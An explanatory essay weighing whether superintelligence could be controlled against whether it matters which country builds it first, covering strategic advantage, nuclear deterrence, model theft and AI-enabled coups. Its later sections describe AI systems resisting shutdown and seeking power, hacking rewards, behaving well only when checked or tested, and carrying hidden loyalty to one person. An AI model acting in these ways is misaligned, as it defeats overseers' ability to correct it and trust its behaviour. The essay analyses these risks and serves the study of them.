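# Whether superintelligence could be controlled, and whether it matters who builds it first

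## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. No existing system is generally considered superintelligent, but several companies say they aim to build one that is, and heads of government were already discussing superintelligence in 2023. The dispute is over what would determine the outcome if someone succeeded.

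The leadership claim is that whichever country or group builds superintelligence first will decide how the future goes, so a particular country (in most versions the United States) has to lead. The opposing control claim is that whether anyone can control such a system matters more than who builds it, and that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine no one can control. Many people accept neither claim because they expect AI to remain an ordinary technology that countries compete over in ordinary ways.

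### What counts as superintelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer milestone, is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Authors differ on how capable those humans must be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions by whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks it must cover. These differences help explain why some researchers say AGI has already arrived and others say it has not.

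Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Rendall and colleagues suggest a mind that might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. *From AGI to ASI* requires a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The reference to groups matters for the leadership claim because a rival state is a large group of experts, with laboratories and a general staff, and a machine that outperforms each of them individually might not outperform all of them together.

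There is also no agreed test. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers have no common conception of intelligence to measure. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, avoid this problem by measuring capabilities separately, but anyone who wants to rank whole systems must then decide how much weight to give each one, such as skill at chemistry or persuasion. The same progress can also look steady on one scale and runaway on another. For example, researchers often rate chess programs in Elo points, a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so a program that doubles its strength every year gains the same number of points every year.

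One proposed test for superintelligence, from *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), would compare a system with teams of human experts on many families of tasks. For each family, the tester takes the gap between the system's average score and the experts', divides it by the standard error of that gap, and counts a win if the result reaches a threshold such as 2 (a gap that chance alone would rarely produce). To qualify as a superintelligence, the system must win in essentially every family and keep improving itself at an increasing rate. The result depends heavily on who picks the tasks, and the field has not agreed on a set.

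The political scientist James Fearon goes further and asks how anyone can constructively define something that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That seems right about the risk, but it doesn't solve the problem of definition. Without a definition, a government racing to build superintelligence could not be sure whether it or its rival had succeeded.

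(The capitalised phrase "Super Intelligence" is a separate matter: since September 2026, US federal agencies have had orders to use it as their name for AI in general.)

### Control, alignment and loss of control

Control means the ability of people to direct, correct and stop an AI system, including when it would otherwise act differently. The last condition matters because a system that obeys when it has no reason to do otherwise reveals little about whether people control it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, similarly defines control in its glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it.

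Alignment is different from control. An AI system is aligned when it has the goals its developers intend. People might control a misaligned system by limiting what it can access, and an aligned system might do what its developers want even if nobody could stop it. The Safety Report's glossary notes that alignment can also be judged against the intentions of users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters because a system that faithfully served the power-hungry government that built it would be aligned with its developer but very bad for neighbouring countries.

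Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system and cannot regain that ability. In practice, people use the term more loosely. The Safety Report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, cites a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology based on whether the operator can still prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. The paper concedes that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. It also quotes a policy practitioner who said the term remains "poorly defined to date".

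*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature also has no established definition of loss of control for AI. Writers treat the phrase as the opposite of control, and it covers both a machine that stops working as people wish and people who lose their hold over the machine. A misbehaving system with a working off switch is out of control only in the first sense. Only permanent loss of control matters to the argument over who builds superintelligence first, since a winner who can switch the system off and try again has still won.

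In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely explain what control is. They define it as people's ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a great harvest. By this definition, people can lose some control to AI that is far from superintelligent.

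Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody, so one group may have it when another has lost it. This complicates the leadership claim. Suppose a country wins the race with a system that it controls completely. Everyone in the countries it then dominates has lost control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, even though the machine obeyed every order. People who live in neither of the leading countries may see little difference between this outcome and one in which the machine itself escapes control.

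### The premise on which the two claims divide

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of researchers, commentators and company heads into three camps. Its "dominance doctrine" corresponds to the leadership claim, and its "extinction doctrine" is the most severe form of the control claim. Its authors are not neutral. Two of them work at ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, and the paper ends with a call for international coordination. However, it rests largely on quotations, which readers can check.

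Laid out as an argument, the leadership claim needs three premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence.
2. The first builder gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals.
3. That builder directs the system.

If all three hold, the first builder's intentions shape what happens next, and it matters a great deal whose intentions those are.

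People who hold the control claim can grant that superintelligence is coming and would bring overwhelming power, but they deny that its builder would direct it. If they are right, the power would exist but no government would hold it. Rendall and colleagues describe this in terms from international relations. A state with superintelligence might replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy that it leads, but a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

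As Amadori and colleagues read the debate, virtually all the experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term also think that people could not control it unless the alignment problem were solved first. The dominance camp is just more optimistic that it will be solved in time. OpenAI, for instance, announced a plan to solve the core technical problems within four years, and admitted in the same announcement that it had no way of steering a potentially superintelligent system. The premise that whoever builds the system will control it is therefore a forecast that alignment research will succeed in time, and building the system first does not make that forecast true.

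Few people hold that forecast with certainty. Several of the paper's quotations for the dominance doctrine come from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He has also put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, including catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse. If leading figures on one side think the other side's fear is roughly that likely to come true, it is probably more useful to ask how much control matters compared with winning than to have a yes-or-no argument about control.

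### When control is the binding constraint

A constraint is binding when loosening it is what improves the result, while loosening the others does little. A small formula shows when control would be the binding constraint on a good outcome. (It is the writer's own illustration and comes from none of the works cited.)

Let *c* be the chance that people control the superintelligence somebody builds, and *w* the chance that the preferred side builds it first. Let *a* be the value of a controlled win by the preferred side, *b* the value of a controlled win by the rival, and *L* the value of losing control. Then

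expected value = *c*[*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*] + (1 − *c*)*L*

Raising *w* a little improves the expected value by *c*(*a* − *b*) times the increase. If the winner has only an even chance of getting a system that obeys, a gain in *w* is therefore worth half what it would be if obedience were certain. Raising *c* a little improves the expected value by *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* − *L* times the increase.

Now put in some numbers. Set *w* = 0.6, *a* = 1 and *L* = −1 throughout, and vary the other two.

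| Chance of control, *c* | Value of a rival's controlled win, *b* | What *w* counts for | What *c* counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

With *b* = 0.2 the rival's win is disappointing but tolerable, and a percentage point of control is worth more than four points of winning. With *b* = −1 the rival's win is exactly as bad as losing control, and the two weights are nearly equal. The only good outcome is then to win and keep control, which has probability *c* times *w*, so raising the lower of the two probabilities helps more. Winning gets more weight than control if control is already more likely than victory, as in the last row, or if the rival's win is clearly worse than losing control, as with *b* = −2.

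The values 1 and −1 only mark the ends of the scale, so *L* = −1 does not mean that losing control would be a mild misfortune. The comparison depends on where *b* falls between them. Someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction, and a rival's victory to mean a bad century, would put *b* close to 1. At *b* = 0.9, with *c* back at 0.5, the weights are 0.05 and 1.96, so who wins hardly matters.

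So the dispute depends on *c* and on *b*, how bad one judges a rival's win to be. Both are hard to determine. The Safety Report finds that experts disagree greatly about the likelihood of losing control, with some calling such scenarios implausible and others taking human extinction seriously. *b* is a political judgement, and a fair amount of argument that sounds technical is really about it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control for fear of falling behind. Taken literally, the slogan puts *b* below −1.

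Even *a* is less secure than it looks. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a winning democracy could stay internally stable, since whoever inside it held the system could override the courts and the army.

The formula assumes that *c* and *w* are independent, though in a real race an effort to raise one may well change the other. It also assumes that both sides have the same chance of keeping control and that somebody will build superintelligence.

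### AI as an ordinary technology

The remaining camp in Amadori and colleagues' scheme does not take that for granted, or does not expect the result to be so drastic. It holds what they call the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will do some or most of the work people do now, faster and more cheaply, without ending humanity or enabling one state to overpower the rest. Their clearest example is Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. They also place essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this camp, even though both predict dramatic advances within a few years. Members of the camp all expect sovereign states and a recognisable economy to survive, though some foresee mass unemployment.

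In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, so leaders who plan for it are relying on several assumptions. They assume that more data and computing power will keep producing better systems, that companies will still be able to pay for the data and computing power, and that statistical methods that still produced made-up basic facts will somehow grow to match the whole breadth of human intelligence. He preferred to see AI as the latest stage in a decades-long growth in the role of mathematics and data in daily life, with familiar problems of privacy, fairness and civil rights.

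He suggested that leaders ask whether worry about superintelligence was taking attention from those problems, being used to justify costly measures, or shutting people out of the debate. As an example, he said the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they placed few requirements on the products the companies were already selling. He also said civil-society groups were left out of the discussions once AI became a matter for the National Security Council and the G7.

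O'Shaughnessy's doubts about forecasting have held up less well than his points about policy. He said only that nothing guaranteed the trend would continue, but it did. The Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming, but it makes it harder to set the possibility aside until better evidence turns up. His questions about the drawbacks of acting on that possibility don't depend on any forecast, and they apply to both the leadership claim and the control claim. Belief that superintelligence is imminent could lead the United States to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, which suits the leadership claim. It could equally lead to a licence requirement for training advanced models, which suits the control claim and which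 he expected to drive out small firms and open-source developers.

Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology may still want their country to lead in it, for the same reasons countries want to lead in aircraft or semiconductors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects some people to push to win the AI race because they foresee a lasting advantage over every other nation. Others will support at least some of the same measures even though they regard that prospect as fantasy. A minister who promises to win the race could belong to either group.

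## How a lead in AI could turn into lasting dominance

People who foresee a lasting advantage over every other nation rely on the second premise of the leadership claim, that the first builder of superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. In most technologies, a lead of a few months gives a country no such advantage. For AI to be different, AI systems would have to speed up AI research enough to widen the lead, and the leader would have to turn its better software into weapons and wealth before rivals copied the software or found a defence. Rivals would also have to be unable to undo the result later.

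### Bostrom's account

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages great enough to bring complete world domination. Advocates of racing usually use milder language. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", which a democratic coalition would combine with offers to share the benefits of AI.

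*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that world domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to threaten destruction, since the dominant power may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, uses a lower standard. It asks whether, if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered", meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power.

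Bostrom uses a ratio to explain why he expects a small lead to grow. The speed at which a system's intelligence rises equals the effort and skill that go into improving it (optimisation power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). At first people supply most of the effort. At what he calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of it, so each improvement helps produce the next. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium-speed takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* does not accept the argument. It could fail if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because recalcitrance may then rise as fast as optimisation power, and progress would not accelerate.

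Bostrom thought that if there were runaway progress in AI, a project that reached superintelligence months before the next could use that time to block its competitors and become a singleton, an entity that gains ultimate power in society and keeps it. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, he considered this possible even without a fast takeoff.

He also distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. In his view the United States had one in 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but did not conquer the world because the moral, economic, political and human consequences would have been too severe. The United States may not have had such an advantage, however. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the chapter, one reader observed that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its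 manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities to atomic bombs would probably not have crippled it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the idea to argue for a national programme in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human and working day and night. If they work on weapons, a country could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Once they solve robotics, factories could build more factories, the economy could grow by tens of percent a year, and the leading country could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

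He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a gap does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

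A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per calendar year, so a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would match the coalition's lead over Iraq. But Aschenbrenner also says a lead of months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. At the same rate, a three-month lead amounts to only two and a half years of military technology, and gaps of that size are common between armies at war. The claim about months therefore holds only if progress is much faster or if weapons work almost as soon as someone thinks of them. He suggests the latter: superhuman hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, small numbers of drones that threaten its leaders, and engineered diseases.

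The rest of his case is about who should win. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey, watch everyone, and so remove the threats that have ended past dictatorships. Aschenbrenner says that he prefers democracies less because their values are better than because nobody knows the right values, and open societies can correct their mistakes. He considers a treaty unlikely to hold, because each side would have too much to gain by breaking out of it. (A lead would also leave time for safety work, he argues.)

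Even if everything he says about dictators is right, the argument could still be wrong, because the lead anyone is likely to have may not bring dominance.

### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months, and the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader then has 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much of it as the follower. This calculation is only an illustration and does not come from any of the works cited.

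| Lead, *L* | Doubling time, *d* | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 |

The second row shows the intelligence explosion described in the leadership claim. The lead in calendar time stays the same, but progress is four times as fast, so the gap grows from 2 times to 16 times. In the third row, the follower also speeds up, by copying or by using its own AI researchers, and cuts the lead to a month, which brings the gap back to 2 times. So faster progress widens a lead only if something stops the follower from benefiting too.

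In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that one faction might come to dominate without any sudden jump. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Within months he had decided that a key part of the argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he restated the argument in a better form, explained the flaw and revised his overall view.

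A multiple of 16 might mean sixteen times the computing work, or tasks sixteen times as long, but neither makes an army sixteen times as strong. The leader's initial size also matters. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion that Grace hosted, considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. He wrote that if the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that 10,000 times would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. Another participant objected that a project would only have to outproduce the world's armies, not the whole world. AI projects have also grown since then, and one that spent $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold gain to reach the size that Christiano's team reached with a gain of 10,000 times.

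The ratio can also understate power. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between a country with sole possession of superintelligence and the conquistadors who overran the Aztecs. The few hundred Spaniards had better weapons, but participants in Grace's discussion pointed out that they also had many local allies and carried diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied that an AI seeking power might find allies in the same way, by advising one human faction against another. That is a fair point, but it makes the outcome depend on politics and luck, which nobody can predict from trends in AI capability.

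Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a small lead in AI may not be enough to dominate a rival. If levels of AI capability are numbered from 1 upwards, perhaps a country at level 30 can dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that at some level a system can dominate everyone who has weaker AI, including a rival just one level behind. Very advanced AI would still overwhelm today's armed forces, but no one would get to use it against them, because the rival's forces would have advanced as well.

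Christiano seems about right to conclude that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, and that without very fast change there is little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Any country that wants to dominate China, Russia or the United States has to neutralize their nuclear weapons. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two Carnegie Endowment researchers, lists three ways AI might do this: find and destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks leaders use to command them, or shoot the missiles down.

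Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably neutralize other countries' nuclear weapons. In his scenario, better sensors would locate even the quietest submarines, drones the size of mice would cross borders to sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. According to a commentary published by Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI, if he is right, the first country to build superintelligence would soon be effectively the only nuclear power, and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. The commentary expresses uncertainty about whether AI could neutralize nuclear weapons.

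Fearon gives the fullest reply, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the RAND Corporation published. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. No one can safely invade North Korea, even though it has less than half of South Korea's population, a tiny economy, and thousands fewer warheads than the United States. He compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side throws the weaker, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares enough can therefore outbid a strong one.

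To escape nuclear deterrence, a country with superintelligence would need either a first strike that destroys every enemy nuclear weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon examines the ways it might achieve either and finds a countermeasure for each.

| Proposed route | Countermeasures Fearon suggests |
|---|---|
| Find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers | Decoys, airborne bombers, hidden warheads in the oceans or in orbit; in a pinch, submarines in lakes such as Baikal or Superior |
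| Cyberattack on command systems | Stricter separation from outside networks, strong encryption, printed code tables |
| Missile defence | Missiles that change course at random, large numbers of decoys, underwater drones, small bombs smuggled in beforehand |

He notes that Russia has already started doing this. Its worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that a missile shield would not stop.

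His more general argument is that a disarming strike needs thousands of pieces of equipment to work together the first time, and no one can rehearse it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a strike takes 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time. The chance that they all work is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to work about 99.99% of the time. Backups would improve the odds, and superintelligence might make every part better, but the attacker would still have to estimate the success rates without a trial, and would lose cities to retaliation if it got them wrong.

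The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the opposing view that the first country to have AGI would keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, so the old logic of deterrence would no longer apply. This assumes that the monopoly would last, which is the point in dispute. A country that still has nuclear-armed submarines at sea can make enforcing a monopoly very dangerous.

A better objection is that people can't say what a superintelligence would be unable to do. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection. He says that if we assume AI could do anything physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, and he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks a less powerful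 AI would have limits. For example, if a general picks the direction of attack by tossing a coin in private, no enemy computer, however clever, can predict his choice before the order goes out.

The argument has gaps. Countermeasures take time, and Fearon himself says that how fast states adopt them depends on politics and organisation. Hiding weapons in an enemy's harbours would also make the world more dangerous, even if it preserved deterrence. And his reasoning applies only to nuclear states. He accepts that AI could help its owner win disputes with a nuclear power over marginal territory, or take territory from states without nuclear weapons. More than a hundred countries have no nuclear weapons, so dominance over them alone would still be a very large gain.

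The think tank's paper sets a lower standard for dominance. North Korea shows that a state can be almost impossible to invade and still not be a great power. If American AI made the rest of the Chinese economy and armed forces obsolete, China's leaders could be as safe from invasion as Kim Jong Un and have about as much influence. Fearon's case against conquest seems strong, but it does much less to rule out such a decline.

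### From an invention to a working weapon

Such a decline would take more than good ideas. A superintelligent design for a drone swarm is of no military use until factories have built the drones and soldiers or robots have learned to operate them. In Perry World House's collection, Fearon describes the thousands of small decisions this requires, made by people who disagree and keep information to themselves. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whoever reorganises their defence industry best, which he thinks depends more on society and government than on AI.

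As a made-up example, suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop and deploy, with four years of research and design followed by six of construction, testing and training. If AI doubles the speed of research and design, the total falls to eight years. If AI makes them sixteen times as fast, the total falls to six years and three months. Even instant research and design would leave the other six years. So if two sides started at the same time, the one with the sixteenfold speedup would deploy the weapon only 21 months before the one with the twofold speedup.

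Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a similar view from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still comes largely from having many of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow things down, but argues that robots would remove them by doing the construction as well as the research. But someone has to build the first generations of robots in ordinary factories, with ordinary supplies of metal and electricity, which would give rivals time to respond. The frictions matter much less to cyberattacks, which need no factories, so hacking is the most plausible way for a short lead to do serious damage. Fearon accepts that AI which could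 find every enemy intrusion and disable the enemy's networks would greatly strengthen ordinary forces, at least for a while. An army that is cut off can usually repair its communications eventually, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical force.

Slow adoption also gives some advantages to the country in second place. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies develop the technology first, obtaining the results through espionage, and then using AI more widely than the Americans do. If adoption is the slow step, the country that develops the most advanced AI may not be the one that benefits most from it.

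### How large the lead is, and how it could leak

The size of the American lead therefore matters, but no single number measures it. Comparisons in months usually track how much later the best Chinese model reached the same score as the best American one on some set of tests. They reveal little about models that companies have built but not released, and they don't directly measure how many chips each country has to run its models or how widely its firms and armed forces use those models. Rendall and colleagues remark that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may well disagree about who is ahead.

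Aschenbrenner used several of these measures in his 2024 assessment. He thought the best Chinese language models were at most comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. Chinese-made AI chips gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of equivalent Nvidia chips. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and thought China was better placed to supply it because in a decade it had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also expected Western laboratories to have better algorithms, an advantage that within a few years might be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large.

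At a doubling time of four months, as in the first row of the table of leads, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 13 months and a hundredfold advantage about 27. If the doubling time is one month, those leads shrink to about three and seven months. This is a problem for the leadership claim, because a fixed technical advantage gives the shortest lead when progress is fastest.

These estimates came from one man, were partly forecasts, and are now more than two years old. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that favours a national project, called Chinese laboratories "genuine contenders, even absent espionage". It cited Chinese plans to spend about $250 billion on infrastructure, adjusted for price differences. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote a chapter in the Perry World House collection, expects other states to stay close behind by default, held back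 mainly by a shortage of computing power to adapt and run advanced systems.

Both he and Aschenbrenner expect theft to close much of the gap. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that leading companies are years away from reliable protection against skilled state attackers, while the same companies talk of extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can withstand the top-priority operations of a well-resourced state.

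Thieves without the weights can still steal the algorithms and train their own system, or use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, obtained through ordinary paid access. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up with it.

Aschenbrenner instead concludes from the same facts that the laboratories need much tighter security. He warns that a less scrupulous rival could steal an automated AI researcher, run its own intelligence explosion faster, and overtake the victim. The warning is reasonable, but it also means that the lead he describes depends on a level of security that no company had reached when he wrote. A stolen model is less useful to a thief with few chips, so a large advantage in computing power might survive the theft of the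 weights, though an advantage only in software probably would not.

Rivals that can't steal the leader's system may try to wreck it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that fear subjugation to consider sabotaging data centres and even launching missile strikes, either of which could hold the leader back. They say none of their points is conclusive, since AI might improve defence more than attack, and an intelligence explosion might put the leader far ahead too quickly for anyone to react.

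Their paper models these doubts as a simple game between two countries, in which better outcomes get higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter.

| Outcome for one country | As advocates of racing see it | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting dominance as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
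| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In the last, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only narrowly true, because a government that took its rival's behaviour as given would still lose nothing by racing. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both score 3, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 and restraint 0. Doubts that a lead would bring lasting dominance therefore weaken the case for racing, but the case for restraint also depends on two further claims in the paper, that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

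### Who would hold the power

The leader discussed so far has been a country, but private companies build the most advanced systems, and Brundage expects government agencies to get theirs mostly from the private sector. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that an American company had developed. If they are right, an American win could give power to the company's board, its chief executive, or whoever controls access to the system, rather than the government.

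A company would have trouble holding out against its own government for long. It has no army, and its data centres are on national territory and need electricity. Christiano thought a state was much more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm plunder the world unpunished. Bostrom expected governments to want to nationalise any project that came close to superintelligence, if they could identify it. But nationalisation would still leave a small group in charge, and that group would also control the police and the army.

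Past seizures of power have needed many people, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep government offices open, and any of them could refuse. Bostrom saw a further obstacle in the conspirators' fear that a smaller group of insiders would overthrow them in turn. AI could remove much of this protection. A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which Fearon cites, describes how the leaders of an AI project, a head of state or military officers could create an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone might also make AI systems loyal to one person in a way that others would find hard to detect. If such systems ran armies of robots and drones, the person they were loyal to would need very few human accomplices.

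Aschenbrenner fears that dictators would do this, but the same mechanism could work in countries that don't already have one. He hopes that the American constitutional tradition would restrain an American winner. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that the traditional checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power, and calls for safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is a strange model for that purpose, because the US president alone can order a nuclear strike and the chain of command mostly makes sure that the order is genuine.

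In the formula for weighing control against winning, *a* stood for the value of a controlled win by the preferred side. That value now looks like an average over very different possible winners, from an elected government under working courts to one executive with a private army of machines. Fearon observes that if AI conferred godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Advocates of a race base their case on an enormous prize, but a larger prize makes it harder to explain why the winners would give any of it up.

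## Why the builder of a superintelligence might not control it

An enormous prize is worth little to a winner who can't direct it. The third premise of the leadership claim says that the builder will direct the system, and Bostrom warned against taking this for granted in *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell did the same in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the bleakest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They disagree about how hopeful to be, but the argument has roughly four steps:

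1. Training rewards what a system does and reveals little about why it does it.
2. The system may therefore end up with goals its developers never intended, because they misstated the goal or because the system learned a different one.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, and shutdown defeats almost all of them, so the system has a reason to gain power and resist shutdown.
4. A system far more capable than its overseers could do both against their wishes.

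A superintelligence would not have to be conscious or hostile to harm people. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of a person who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without any malice toward the ants.

### What training puts into a system

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals through training rather than writing them in directly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the system tries things, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward only stands in for what the developers want, and they may choose it badly. Russell compares them to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Rendall and colleagues say that some systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, and cite the OpenAI agents that broke into the company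 Hugging Face in July 2026.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen score. Suppose an assistant earns reward whenever its trainers see it answer honestly. A system that values honesty would earn full reward, but so would one that has learned to please whoever is checking. The trainers can't tell them apart by their scores, because the two behave differently only when nobody checks. Testing may not reveal the difference either, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behavior.

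Yudkowsky uses human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people who understand this still use contraception, and very few men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten concludes that knowing what your creator wants is different from wanting it yourself. So a superintelligence could understand human values better than any philosopher and still not act on them.

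Many researchers reply that alignment can improve along with capability, which would break the argument here. Modern language models usually pick up the intended meaning of a request as well as its literal one, so Midas would have done better with one of them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, lists this among several ways the problem might be easier than it looks. Training might also teach systems firm limits on the means they use, just as most people who want money don't rob banks. Or developers might control a system's goals imperfectly, but well enough to ensure a minimal respect for humans.

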